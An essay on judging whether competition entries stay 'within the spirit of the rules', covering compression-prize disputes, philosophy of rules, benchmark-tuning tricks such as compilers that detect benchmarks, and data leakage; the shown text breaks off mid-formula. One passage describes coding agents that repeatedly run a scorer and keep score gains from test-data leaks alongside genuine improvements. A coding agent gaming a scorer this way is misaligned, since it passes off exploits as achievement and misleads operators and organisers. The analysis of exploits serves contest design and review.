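# Specifying "within the spirit of the rules" for automated competitions

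## Automated competitions and the gap between the scoring code and its purpose

An automated competition is a contest in which a program scores the entries. Machine-learning researchers, data-compression enthusiasts and companies with a prediction problem run them. The organisers publish a problem and written rules, and entrants submit entries, usually predictions or working code. The organisers' code, called the scorer, runs each entry and returns its score, and a public leaderboard ranks the entrants by score.

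Automated competitions are cheap to run and hard to accuse of favouritism. But the score never exactly matches the organisers' goal, and an entrant who notices the difference can win without achieving anything the organisers care about. Some organisers therefore add a rule requiring entries to stay "within the spirit" of the contest. Applying this rule fairly requires knowing why the score and the goal differ.

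### The parts of a contest

Automated competitions usually have three parts: a public training dataset, competitors who try to infer a prediction rule from it, and a scoring referee that runs each rule on test data the competitors cannot access. *Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) takes these parts from the Common Task Framework, the statistician David Donoho's account of how machine-learning contests work. According to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues, 2025), the American defence research agency DARPA adopted the framework in 1986 to advance machine translation.

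Hidden test data are the main safeguard against entries that score well without serving the competition's purpose. If entrants had the test answers, they could submit those and get a perfect score without solving the problem. Hiding the data forces an entry to handle cases its maker has not seen. This protection weakens with use, because a leaderboard gives entrants feedback during the contest. Each submission reveals a little about the hidden data, so someone who submits often enough can tune an entry to that particular test.

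In the simplest contests, entrants receive the test questions without the answers and send back predictions, which give organisers almost nothing to check for compliance with the rules. In others, entrants send code, and the platform runs it on data they have never seen. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens point out that code submissions let organisers limit the computing power an entry uses and check that it follows the rules.

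Ustyuzhanin and Carlens count 367 contests in 2023 that offered more than $1,000 in prizes or had a link to an academic conference. Third-party platforms such as Kaggle hosted 317 of them, but someone still has to decide what the rules mean. Goldshteyn (2006), in *Hutter prize entries?*, asked a Usenet discussion group why the candidate entries had vanished from the website of the Hutter Prize, a contest that pays for smaller compressed versions of a Wikipedia extract. The programmer Matt Mahoney replied that the rules and the winner, if any, were in dispute. Mahoney added that Marcus Hutter, the sponsor, would settle both questions "since it's his money".

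### Score, rules and purpose

In an automated competition, what the scorer computes can differ from what the written rules require, and both can differ from the purpose claim, which is the statement about the world that a high score is meant to support.

Mahoney runs the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a close relative of the Hutter Prize. Its scorer ranks programs by the compressed size of a one-gigabyte text file called enwik9 plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor. Mahoney's stated goal is to encourage research in artificial intelligence and language processing, not to find the best all-round compression program. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely strings and long codes to unlikely ones, so a program that assigns a higher probability to "recognize speech" than to "reckon eyes peach" will produce a smaller file. The purpose claim is roughly that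 a smaller total reflects a better model of language.

The written rules differ from both the scoring code and its purpose. Under the *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a program must be free to download and test, and it must not violate another program's licence. A program that infringed a licence would be ineligible even if it compressed better than all its rivals and contained a real advance in language modelling. The rules also exclude a new graphical interface for an existing compressor. Such an interface would earn the same score as the old program without adding to anyone's understanding of language.

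Legitimate optimisation improves the score in a way that the purpose claim is meant to reward, such as finding a better method of guessing the next word in Mahoney's benchmark. An exploit improves the score without making the purpose claim truer. If the benchmark counted only the compressed file, an entrant could put the whole of enwik9 inside the decompressor, submit an empty compressed file, and score zero bytes. Mahoney prevents this by also counting the size of the decompressor.

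The definition of an exploit does not refer to motive. Suppose a contest asks for methods of detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its purpose claim is that the winning method recognises the disease. If most of the sick patients came from one hospital, and that hospital stamps its films in the corner, a neural network can score well by learning to detect the stamp. The network's maker may not know this, but the score is no better as evidence that the network recognises pneumonia than if the exploit had been deliberate.

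The X-ray contest is also a verifiable-but-subtle task, because a machine can compute the score but judging whether the entry earned it properly takes expertise. Counting correct diagnoses takes seconds, but someone who understands both radiology and neural networks may need days to find out whether the network based its diagnoses on the lungs or on the corner of the film. Disputes over the spirit of the rules cluster in tasks like this because everyone can see the score before anyone has established how the entry earned it.

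### Why more code does not close the gap

Writing a check for an exploit is often the right response, as with counting the decompressor's size in a compression contest. This approach does not generalise, because a check only catches techniques that somebody has already imagined.

The Hutter Prize's organisers anticipated one way an entrant could exploit a rule change. They decided to make the target easier by around 1.5% a year so that somebody would win soon. According to *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the prize's own website, they spread the change over small daily steps to prevent a quick win by whoever first noticed the looser target. But organisers must anticipate every possible technique, while an entrant needs only one that they missed. Mahoney's benchmark openly allows for such omissions, since its rules "may change at any time" in the interest of fairness and accuracy.

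A deeper obstacle is that organisers cannot learn everything they want to know from an entry's output. A scorer that works from predictions must give two identical lists the same score, even if one came from a program that learned the subject and the other from a program whose maker found a leaked copy of the answers. Refining the formula cannot separate them, because they differ only in where the information came from. The output also doesn't show the entrant's intent or whether the method is general, since a method that works only on this test can produce the same predictions on it as a general one. Organisers can recover some of this information by requiring source code and training records, but a person or some other fallible judge then has to read them.

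Strict checks exclude good ideas along with bad ones. On the programming podcast CoRecursive, the hosts read out the terms of the Hutter Prize, which require the entrant's program and the archive it produces to total less than about 110 million bytes. That limit makes it very hard to hide the text inside the program, but it also rules out almost any large language model. A model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about a gigabyte even at one byte per parameter, which is about nine times the limit before counting the archive. Yet these models are extremely good at predicting text, which is the ability the contest exists to encourage. A reasonable defence of the rule is that a gigabyte of text has not been compressed if compressing it requires a gigabyte of software. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how one interprets the contest's purpose, which the scoring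 code cannot determine.

### The Goldman and Craig compression dispute

A small dispute from 2001 illustrates most of these difficulties. Mike Goldman offered $5,000 to anyone who could compress a file of random data. A contestant paid a $100 deposit, refundable on success, and chose the length of the file, which Goldman then generated and sent. To win, the contestant had to send back a decompressor and a compressed file that were together smaller than the original and restored it exactly. The contest was not automated, but a program could have checked both conditions.

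Goldman had good reason to think his money was safe. There are 2^N different files of N bits, but only 2^N − 1 shorter files, counting the empty one. A lossless method has to give every original its own compressed version, or the decompressor could not tell them apart, so no method can shrink them all. The share of files that a method can shrink by a given amount also roughly halves with each additional bit saved, and Goldman's contestants had to save enough to offset the size of the decompressor. The challenge was aimed at inventors who claimed they could compress anything, a familiar presence on the Usenet group comp.compression. Its purpose claim was that a winner could do something mathematically impossible.

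Patrick Craig took up the offer. As Toohey (2025), in *Coding challenge goes wrong*, tells it, the opening came in March 2001, when Goldman casually agreed that a contestant could send several compressed files instead of one. Craig asked for a file of three megabytes and cut it into 219 pieces. He made the cuts at places where the character "5" occurred, and at those places he threw the "5" away. His decompressor glued the pieces back together and put a "5" at each join. Craig reported these sizes to Goldman:

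| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Original file | 3,145,728 |
| All the compressed pieces | 3,145,528 |
| Decompressor | 156 |
| Total submitted | 3,145,684 |
| Saving | 44 |

(The figures do not quite tally. Cutting a file into 219 pieces makes 218 joins, while the byte counts imply 200 missing characters. The trick works the same way on either number.)

Craig had removed 200 bytes from the data, and the decompressor took up 156 bytes. To put a "5" back, the decompressor had to know where it belonged, and that information was in the lengths of the pieces. A computer's filesystem records each file's length outside the file, so the usual count of a file's size does not include that record. The file names similarly recorded the order of the pieces.

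By a rough calculation, Craig had moved several hundred bytes of information into the lengths of the pieces, where the score did not count it. Writing down any length up to 3,145,728 takes 22 bits, so 219 lengths take 4,818 bits, or about 602 bytes. The average piece is only about 14,400 bytes long, so a more compact scheme might come close to 14 bits per length, but the lengths would still need about 383 bytes. Both figures are much larger than the 44 bytes he saved. If Craig had packed the pieces into a single file, he would have had to store the lengths inside it, and the result would have been larger than the original.

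Goldman refused to pay and threatened legal action. His technical argument was that "EOF does not consume less space than '5'" (EOF means end of file). Ending one file and starting another takes at least as much space as the character it replaces, so Craig had only moved data to another part of the filesystem. This is correct as an account of compression. It also matched the convention on comp.compression, where regulars counted any outside information a decompressor needs, such as a file name or a length in bits, towards the compressed size.

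Craig did not dispute the technical point. "The Challenge had nothing to do with compressing data," he wrote. The task as worded was to recreate the original file from a decompressor and several files that together were smaller than the original, and he had done it. Goldman could have kept the one-file limit or counted the filesystem's records, but did neither. One commenter in the newsgroup debate went further and asked who had been tricking whom, since Goldman was taking deposits on a challenge he believed nobody could meet.

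By the definitions above, Craig's entry was clearly an exploit. It met both tests and complied with the rules as Goldman had amended them, but it gave no support to the claim that anybody can compress random data. Whether Craig should have received the $5,000 is a separate question. Goldman wrote the terms and loosened them himself, and he had reserved no right to reject an entry that met them. But Craig obtained the crucial concession without revealing why he wanted it, and it is odd to call a slice of the original with one character missing a "compressed file". Craig seems to have had the better case for the money, though a narrower one than his admirers suppose. Nobody ever ruled on the dispute; Craig withdrew his claim, and Goldman kept the $100.

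A similar challenge from the same period caused less controversy. In 2002 the programmer Mark Nelson began inviting people to compress a file of a million random digits, and Nelson (2009) reported in *The Million Random Digit Challenge* that nobody had succeeded in seven years. His terms required the program, "plus any associated data file", to be smaller than the target. This wording does not mention filesystem records either, and a determined reader might still have argued that it allowed 219 data files. But it did at least refer to a single data file, a limit that Goldman gave up.

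### What coding agents changed

Craig needed an idea, some patience and a conversation with the organiser. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise programs with little supervision, need much less. Slashdot's *Exhausted Man Defeats AI Model In World Coding Championship* (2025) reported that a programmer named Debiak beat an AI model in July 2025 after coding for ten hours on minimal sleep. Stamina used to limit how many ideas an entrant could try, but an agent is limited by its operator's budget, so one person can prepare dozens of variants of an entry where a tired human would have prepared two.

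The search for loopholes speeds up for the same reason. An agent with a copy of the scorer can change something, run the scorer, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat this all night. A better method and a leak in the test data can both improve the score, so unless the agent has good instructions and follows them, it will keep both, and its operator may submit the result without knowing which one raised the score. Craig's question about sending several files could have warned Goldman, if Goldman had wondered why anyone would ask it, but an organiser gets no such questions from an automated search.

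Reviewing entries has not sped up as much as producing them. In a contest with a subtle task, such as OpenAI's Parameter Golf of 2026, somebody has to work out how an entry got a surprising score. An expert who needs an hour for each entry can review about forty in a working week, while a single entrant with a few agents can produce that many overnight.

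## What "the spirit of the rules" can mean, and who may say so

When a reviewer knows how an entry got its score and the method breaks no written rule, the decision to accept it depends on what the reviewer takes "the spirit of the rules" to mean. Philosophers of sport and law have three main accounts. Formalists look only at the written rules, conventionalists look at the players' shared understanding, and interpretivists look at the best interpretation of the game's purpose.

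An invented contest shows where they disagree. Organisers offer a prize for the fastest sorting program. The rules require a program to put every list in ascending order, on one processor, without using the internet. Entrants receive a few sample lists, and the scorer times each program on a thousand hidden lists of a million numbers each. One entrant looks closely at the samples and finds them almost in order already. The organisers had made every list, hidden ones included, by taking a million numbers in order and swapping a thousand neighbouring pairs. The entrant therefore submits insertion sort, a textbook method that moves each number back past any larger ones in front of it. The approximate number of comparisons per list, next to a standard general method called merge sort, is:

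| Method | Nearly sorted list | Shuffled list |
|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | 10 million | 19 million |
| Insertion sort | 1 million | 250 billion |

Insertion sort wins easily. It would also sort a shuffled list correctly, but in minutes where merge sort needs a fraction of a second.

### Formalism: the written rules

Formalists hold that a game is its written rules, so whatever the rules permit is fair. They usually start from *The Elements of Sport*, by the philosopher Bernard Suits (1973). Suits argues that a game has a goal one can describe without mentioning the game, such as having a boxing opponent down for a count of ten. Shooting the opponent would achieve that efficiently. Boxing is a game because its "constitutive rules" forbid the most efficient means, and because boxers accept those rules for the sake of the activity they make possible. Someone who breaks a constitutive rule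 is not playing the game and so cannot win it, which means a runner who crosses the line first by cutting across the infield has not won the race.

Formalism is the view that the rules alone separate permitted means from forbidden ones, so an entrant who follows them has competed legitimately. On this view the sorting entrant deserves the prize. The organisers made a poor set of lists, and they can shuffle the next set. Patrick Craig's reply to Mike Goldman in the 2001 compression dispute was also formalist, since he cited only the terms of the challenge. Formalism is attractive because it gives entrants fair notice. They can find out what counts before they spend a month on an entry, and an organiser who dislikes the winner cannot add a requirement afterwards.

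The main objection is that the rules of an automated competition serve something outside the contest. Suits illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between Smith and Jones, who are both travelling from A to C. Smith wants to hear a concert at C and cannot see why a rule forbids the short way through B. Jones is in a race and has no interest in C itself, so for Jones the rule makes the trip worth taking. Organisers of a sorting contest resemble Smith. They want to know which program sorts fastest, and the rules exist to make the result believable. Entrants may be more like Jones and enjoy the race, but a formalist ruling can produce a winner without showing the organisers which program sorts fastest.

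### Conventionalism: the players' shared understanding

Formalism also fits poorly with how people actually play games. Fred D'Agostino's article "The Ethos of Games" (1981), the standard source for conventionalism, uses basketball as an example. The written rules forbid a great deal of physical contact, yet players bump into each other constantly and referees allow much of it. If breaking a rule meant no longer playing, hardly anyone would have finished a game of basketball. Suits partly answers this by saying that some rules carry a fixed penalty and that breaking one of those is a move within the game. His answer does not cover contact that the referee sees and chooses not to penalise.

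D'Agostino concludes that every game has an ethos, a set of unofficial conventions for applying the official rules. Players use it to distinguish conduct that the rules permit, conduct that breaks a rule but that everyone accepts, and conduct that nobody accepts. Even calls that look mechanical may depend on such conventions. Tallarita (2026) argues in *Calling Balls and Strikes* that baseball umpires rely on shared practices and unwritten principles about the game to interpret whether a pitch was a strike.

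For the sorting contest, a conventionalist would ask what people who write sorting programs regard as normal. They have long welcomed methods that use existing order. Python's built-in sort, for example, has looked for stretches already in order since 2002. Unlike insertion sort, however, it stays fast on shuffled lists. Experienced programmers might well accept an entry that benefits from existing order but reject one that depends on it. Competitive programmers, who are used to tailoring a solution to the stated input, might accept both.

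The disagreement between those two groups shows the weakness of the account. A new contest has no settled community, and an established one may attract newcomers with different habits. A shared understanding can also be a bad one. Many professional cyclists in the 1990s treated doping as a normal part of the job, but that did not make it fair. Likewise, if forty entrants all tune their programs to the nearly sorted lists, the practice has become customary, but the leaderboard is still useless as a guide to sorting programs. Conventions are good evidence of what entrants could reasonably expect, which matters when an organiser is deciding how harshly to treat someone, but they are weaker evidence of what a contest should reward.

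### Interpretivism: the point of the game

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin worked through a chess example in "Hard Cases" (1975). Under a tournament rule, a player who "unreasonably" annoys an opponent forfeits the game. The Russian grandmaster Mikhail Tal once smiled at Bobby Fischer in a way that unnerved him, and the question is whether the referee should stop play.

Dworkin's referee may not rule on personal convictions alone. One who thinks that clever people already get too much out of life cannot use the forfeit rule to make cleverness matter less. The referee starts from the shared view that chess is an intellectual game. That view is too abstract to settle the case, because chess might be intellectual as poker is, where unsettling an opponent is part of the skill, or as mathematics is, where it is not. The referee tests each picture against the rules and practices of chess.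 If both fit about equally well, the referee has to rule by whichever gives the better account of what intellect is. Dworkin insists that this ruling decides what the players are already entitled to, because by entering the tournament they consented to its rules, and so to the best reading of them.

J. S. Russell applied this approach to sport in the 1999 article "Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?", which the podcast *Sports Ethics Show* (2018) describes as one of the first explicit attempts to explain and apply interpretivism. Russell's best-known example is an 1887 baseball game in which a Louisville player named Reddy Mack crossed home plate, then jostled the opposing catcher so that a teammate could score. The rules forbade base runners to interfere with fielders, but Mack was no longer a base runner once he had scored. The umpire disallowed the second run anyway. Russell thinks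 this was right, because officials should interpret the rules to protect the skills that the game is meant to test, which in baseball do not include wrestling.

Appeals to the spirit can also help a competitor. In 1983 umpires cancelled a home run by George Brett of Kansas City because pine tar, which helps a batter's grip, covered too much of his bat. The league's president restored the home run, finding that the umpires' decision did not fit the intent or spirit of the rules.

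An interpretivist judging the sorting contest would look for the account that makes the most sense of its features. The organisers advertised for the fastest "sorting program" without mentioning any particular kind of list. They also hid the test lists, which suggests that they wanted programs that could handle unfamiliar data. The purpose claim is therefore probably that the winner sorts lists quickly in general, and insertion sort's victory does not support that claim. If the announcement had said that the lists came from a bank's transaction log, whose entries arrive almost in time order, the same reasoning would favour the entrant.

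Critics object that this lets reviewers present their own preferences as the spirit of the rules. Two honest referees could disagree about Tal's smile, and neither could prove the other wrong. Dworkin replies that players are entitled to the referee's best judgment of their rights, even though that judgment is fallible. His reply is fair, but it means entrants must trust someone who may be embarrassed by the result.

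Dworkin also gives his chess referee less freedom than many organisers would like. The referee interprets a word already in the rules, "unreasonably". Dworkin remarks that a chess referee who relied on a rule nobody had heard of would probably lose the job. The organisers of the sorting contest have no such term to interpret, except perhaps "sorting program". Russell's umpire went further than Dworkin's referee could. An organiser who wants to reject entries for violating the contest's purpose has a much stronger case if the rules include a spirit clause, a written standard that lets organisers reject an entry that breaks no specific rule.

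### Why careful wording runs out

Better drafting can only partly solve this problem, for reasons the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that no vehicle may enter the park plainly covers a car, a bus or a motorcycle, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. These have some features of the plain cases and lack others, and the word "vehicle" cannot settle whether they count. Adding rules of interpretation helps only a little, since those rules use general words too. Hart calls this uncertainty about how rules apply their "open texture".

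Language is part of the problem, but Hart thinks that people could not write a complete rule even in a better language. They do not know every combination of facts that will come up, so they have not fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles had chosen quiet over cars, but had never compared quiet with children's pleasure in toy cars. When the first toy car arrives, an official has to make that choice, which settles the rule's aim a little further.

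The sorting organisers, for example, may never have asked themselves whether speed on nearly sorted lists matters to them. Dworkin would say that their contest implies a best answer and that the entrant has a right to it. Hart would say that at some point the organisers are choosing between reasonable alternatives and should admit it. Hart seems closer to the truth where organisers have published only one vague sentence about their goals, because that gives little basis for deciding which reading is best. A detailed statement of purpose strengthens Dworkin's position.

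Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, argued that readers need a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear, not only in borderline cases. His *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) replied to an earlier version of Hart's argument. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule against vehicles in the park was meant for it.

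Many exploits resemble the truck more than the roller skates. Insertion sort is undeniably a sorting program, so organisers can exclude it only if they may set aside a clear word when the rule's purpose points elsewhere. Whether they may do so can reasonably differ from rule to rule. *Are there any Rules?* (Endicott, 2001) compares two rules that look equally firm. A driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital may well persuade an English court that going through a red light was lawful, but a chess player will not persuade anyone that a bishop may move sideways. Organisers would do well to treat a size limit like the rule for the bishop, since entrants need one number that holds for everybody. A rule against "using outside data" is more like the red light, because somebody will eventually have a good reason to break it that its drafters did not foresee.

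### When a rule is worth its cost

A rule is a requirement whose content is fixed before anyone acts, while a standard is one whose application somebody judges afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compares the costs of the two. He treats the timing as the essential difference and keeps it separate from how detailed a law is. A rule can be short or fill a volume, and so can the considerations behind a standard.

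Writing a rule costs more at the start, because lawmakers have to investigate and decide in advance. A standard costs more each time somebody applies it, because that person has to do the investigating. How often the question will arise should therefore decide between them. In symbols, let F be the extra cost of working out a rule in advance, n the number of cases, s the cost of deciding one case under a standard, and r the cost of deciding it under a rule. The rule is cheaper when

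F < n(s − r).

Suppose organisers need 30 hours to research and draft a rule on how programs may use memory. Judging a disputed entry takes three hours under a standard and half an hour under the rule, so the rule makes up its drafting time after twelve disputes. Kaplow also counts the effort people spend working out what the law requires before they act. If 200 entrants each spend an hour guessing how the organisers will view some common technique, they use 200 hours between them, far more than the 30 needed to draft the rule, so the organisers should have written it.

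Rules suit anything that affects every entry, such as deadlines, file sizes and permitted hardware, while a standard suits rare surprises, because rules drafted for those would mostly cover situations that never occur. A standard can also become more like a rule over time if organisers publish their rulings with reasons. The next entrant with the same technique can then read the answer, and the organisers don't have to repeat the investigation.

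### A general standard behind simple rules

Kaplow's comparison is easiest to use when the number of cases does not depend on the wording of the law, but in taxation it does. A gap in the rules may concern a transaction that almost nobody carries out, but once advisers notice that it saves money, they will sell it to thousands of clients. In "Formalism in the Tax Law" (1999), the legal scholar David Weisbach argues from this that a tax authority relying only on specific rules has to write one for each rare transaction that the existing rules treat too generously, and every new rule has edges for advisers to exploit. A general anti-abuse standard, which lets the authority override the literal result when a transaction abuses the rules, removes the need for most of these additions, so the specific rules can stay simple and deal with common transactions.

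The argument applies well to automated competitions, where entrants search for the cases that the drafters missed. Without a general standard, the organisers of the sorting competition would have to rule out programs tuned to nearly sorted lists, then to lists in reverse order, then to lists with only a few different values, and so on. One sentence requiring programs to be fast on lists in general would cover all these cases and leave the rest of the rules short enough for people to read.

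Critics usually reply that such a standard makes outcomes unpredictable. When the US Treasury adopted an anti-abuse regulation for partnerships in 1995, critics complained that a transaction could count as abusive even if it passed all the older tests that courts used against tax avoidance. Taxpayers who had followed every specific rule could no longer be sure of the result. In 2010, Congress put a related doctrine into statute without saying clearly when it applies. A contest has the same problem on a smaller scale. The clause may deter the wrong people, because cautious entrants will abandon good ideas that look faintly suspicious while bold ones will take the risk.

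Both sides have a point, and how much uncertainty a standard creates depends on how organisers use it. Hart observes that even a very vague standard, such as a "fair rate" for a public utility, has cases at either extreme that nobody disputes. An organiser who invokes a spirit clause only against entries that plainly defeat the purpose claim keeps the rules mostly predictable, but using the clause to settle every close argument in effect replaces the rules.

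Anti-abuse standards in tax law normally work only in the government's favour. The government may argue that a transaction's substance differs from its legal form, while taxpayers generally have to accept the form they chose. A spirit clause that only lets organisers reject entries is one-sided in the same way. This can be defended because entrants choose their techniques and can ask about them in advance, but it means that a competitor in George Brett's position could not appeal to the clause.

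### Who has the last word

For a formalist, authority lies in the text. Organisers may write whatever rules they like before the contest opens, but after that their reading carries no special weight, and an entrant with a better reading is right. A conventionalist places authority in the community, so an organiser unsure whether an entry is allowed should consult experienced competitors and look at how earlier contests treated similar techniques. On this view, a ruling that astonishes almost all competitors is probably wrong. However, the people best qualified to advise are often competing against the entry.

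Interpretivists usually leave the decision with the organiser but limit the reasons that count. The organiser's unpublished wishes carry little weight. The decision should rest on the account of the spirit of the rules that best fits the announcement, the rules and earlier rulings, and an entrant can argue about that account on equal terms with the organiser.

Someone still has to settle disputes, and the authority to do so is easily confused with the authority to decide anything at all. Hart imagines players who used to keep their own score and then appoint a human official scorer. The scorer's decisions are final but can still be wrong, because the scorer has a duty to apply the same scoring rule that the players applied before. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, the players would have a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Lenta and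 Beck note that final authority brings a risk of error, bias and corruption in both games and law.

Marcus Hutter's decision on the disputed Hutter Prize entries would be final because the money was his, but that is no reason to think it would be correct. Entrants also contribute, often months of work, and they do so relying on the published terms. An organiser who reserves "sole discretion" may have the power to end disputes, but still owes it to entrants to apply those terms honestly.

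Of the three accounts, interpretivism suits automated competitions best, because these contests have a purpose that organisers can state and entrants can read. Organisers still need the other two, because formalism is right about size limits and deadlines, and conventions show what an entrant could fairly have expected. Interpretivism also offers a way to deal with bad rulings. Dworkin argues that a judge may treat an earlier decision as a mistake, letting its direct result stand but not extending its reasoning to new cases. If the organisers of a sorting contest wrongly gave insertion sort the prize, they could let the winner keep it and still reject the next program that depends on a quirk of the test lists.

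## Tests for telling legitimate optimisation from an exploit

Even when an organiser knows what a contest is for, somebody has to decide whether a particular technique serves that purpose. Computer manufacturers argued about this long before most machine-learning contests existed. They advertise their machines with benchmark results, and many of them also write compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. A manufacturer can therefore raise its score without changing the hardware, either by improving its compiler or by fitting the compiler to the benchmark.

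Many of these arguments concerned SPEC, an industry body that publishes sets of programs for manufacturers to run and time. A SPEC score is meant to show that a machine will run customers' own programs fast. In January 1996, after engineers found a fault in the compiler behind Intel's SPEC results, John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, posted a seven-step scale of benchmark tuning to the Usenet group comp.arch. The scale survives in a collection of his posts that opens with *gcc as benchmark?* (Mashey, 1995).

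### Mashey's scale

The steps run from sensible to dishonest:

1. Compile the benchmark with ordinary settings, as many customers would.
2. Study where the program spends its time, choose settings carefully, and rewrite the code if the benchmark allows it.
3. Use the benchmark to find weaknesses in the compiler, and fix them.
4. Add optional compiler settings, some of which may help only this benchmark.
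5. Add optimisations aimed precisely at the benchmark that do little for other programs.
6. Make the compiler recognise the benchmark itself.
7. Aim so narrowly that the compiler produces incorrect code, which the benchmark happens not to expose.

Mashey thought that everybody fixed weaknesses in their compilers and that this was good, especially when the fixes helped other programs. He also warned against confusing precise targeting of a benchmark with a general advance that happens to ruin it. His example of a benchmark ruined by a general advance was matrix300, a matrix program in SPEC's 1989 set. SPEC had included it to exercise a computer's memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache, and matrix300 often used numbers that were not there, which is called a cache miss. Compiler writers then automated a technique called blocking, which works on one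 small piece of a matrix at a time so that the numbers stay in the cache. According to the course notes *SPEC Benchmarks*, blocking made matrix300's cache misses almost negligible, and SPEC dropped the program from its 1992 release.

Even this example is somewhat ambiguous. The notes describe an IBM workstation whose higher matrix300 result depended on special compiler settings. The technique was general, but the testers used the settings only for matrix300 and one other program in the set.

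The string copy in Dhrystone, a small artificial benchmark, is a better example of precise targeting. Dhrystone spent much of its time copying a 30-character string. One compiler for Intel's i860 processor padded the string to 32 bytes, aligned it in memory, and replaced the copying routine with two 16-byte loads and two 16-byte stores. Dhrystone results were 30–40% higher than one would have expected. The code was correct, but Mashey had never seen a real program that spent as much as 40% of its time copying strings, or one whose strings were all the same length.

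He put the optimisation for eqntott, one of the six programs in SPEC's 1992 integer set, in the same class. Compiler writers raised the overall SPECint92 score by about 20% by targeting a few lines of eqntott. Because that score was the geometric mean of the six programs' results, this means eqntott ran about three times as fast (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

One Fortran compiler searched its input for the word "DONGARRA". Jack Dongarra was an author of LINPACK, a well-known benchmark for solving linear equations, so finding his name suggested that the input was LINPACK, and the compiler could emit perfect code for it. A compiler for an early Motorola processor was a more extreme case. It produced fast code for the Dhrystone benchmark by relying on a string's position in memory, and the program crashed if anyone moved the string, which the language allowed.

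### Click's objection

The compiler engineer Cliff Click disagreed about eqntott. He argued that the optimisation was a special case of vectorising small numbers, which means packing several together and processing them in one operation. A program that filters a large image with one byte per pixel should do this.

Mashey replied that they did not really disagree. He would not object to a general vectoriser that sped up eqntott along with plenty of other code, but everything he had seen suggested that compiler writers had built precise recognisers for eqntott. Click had conceded much of this, writing that compilers generally looked for a pattern very close to the eqntott code, both for safety and because the general version was hard to build.

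Mashey had the stronger argument, since a customer gets the compiler and not the idea behind it. But Click had found a real difficulty, because almost any trick is a special case of a respectable technique, and whether it looks general depends on how broadly someone describes it.

Another weakness of the scale is that it combines harm and intent in a single ranking. In January 1996 Mashey put special code that breaks in real life at the dishonest end, beyond benchmark detection. In a shorter list that December, he called searching for "DONGARRA" "clearly unethical" and the broken code only "probably wrong". Both orders are reasonable, because broken code may do customers more harm but can be an honest mistake, whereas searching for "DONGARRA" is deliberate. It is therefore more useful to test for harm and intent separately.

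### Generality

A technique passes the generality test if it improves results on tasks that the purpose claim covers but were not used to choose or tune it. An optimisation that fails this test badly is a benchmark special, and SPEC now has written tests for identifying one.

Organisers can often run this test by changing the task in ways that should not matter. Deleting Dongarra's name from the input would defeat the compiler that searched for it. The string-copy optimisation in Dhrystone would still work if every variable were renamed, but not if the string were passed by its address, which would hide its contents from the compiler. Organisers could test a general vectoriser on an image filter that its developers had never seen.

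The test refers to the purpose claim because no technique helps with everything. Insertion sort fails the test in a contest about sorting lists in general, but passes in one about sorting a bank's transaction log, provided it also works on later logs from the same bank.

### Information

The information test concerns what information an entry used rather than how widely it works. Machine-learning researchers call a violation "leakage". *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines this as introducing information about the target (the quantity to be predicted) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from".

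Much depends on the word "legitimately". Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich (2011), in an earlier paper also called *Leakage in data mining*, treated legitimacy as a relation between two variables. A variable x is legitimate for a target y if the person who wants the prediction could observe x for the purpose of inferring y. If legit{y} is the set of all such variables, an entry passes when

x ∈ legit{y} for every x that the entry used to predict y.

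The definition rules out copying the answers, because the target is never in its own set. It also rules out less obvious inputs. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether a patient took drugs for hypertension. The researchers were entitled to hold that record, but a doctor assessing a new patient would not have it. If the doctor already knew about the drugs, there would be little left to predict.

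The test therefore depends on what somebody using the method for its stated purpose could know, not on what the entrant managed to obtain. Applying it takes knowledge of the particular problem, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan, who sort leakage into eight types, do not subdivide illegitimate features. Specialists often get it wrong. The running list of leakage errors that accompanies *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* includes a 2023 review of 171 papers on law, which found problems in 156 of them. Those problems included illegitimate features.

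Contest organisers have an advantage over scientists because they can write down what information entrants may use. In the compression contests, entrants may study the target file as closely as they like, since everybody has it. A forecasting contest could instead allow only information published before a certain date. An entrant who uses a newspaper published after that date then fails the test, even if the newspaper is free to read.

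### Causation

A technique passes the causation test if using it, with everything else held the same, improves the quantity that the purpose claim is about. It fails if it raises the score without changing that quantity. This test is close to the definition of an exploit, but it adds a comparison of results with and without the technique.

Computer scientists have drawn this distinction for people who adapt to automated decisions. *Strategic Classification* (2015) gave an early definition of gaming as the use of methods that break no rule and are not dishonest but "give the individual an unintended advantage". This definition is too broad because it would include a compiler that automatically avoids the memory traffic in matrix300. SPEC wanted that benchmark to exercise memory and did not intend anyone to avoid the traffic, but a compiler that can do so automatically is better for it.

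Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, replaced intention with cause and effect. In their example, a software company uses a program to screen job applicants, and the program gives credit for contributions to open-source projects. Applicants notice and contribute more. Whether this makes them better engineers depends on which of two causal diagrams is true, where an arrow means that changing one thing changes the next:

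- skill → contributions → the program's prediction
- contributions → skill, and contributions → the program's prediction

In the first diagram, skilled people tend to contribute, but contributing doesn't make anyone more skilled, so extra contributions raise only the prediction. In the second, people learn by contributing, so extra contributions raise both the prediction and their skill. The company would see the same applications in either case, with more contributions in them.

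In symbols, let f be the screening rule and Y the applicants' true skill. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that the rule encourages as

I(f) = E[Y after applicants adapt to f] − E[Y],

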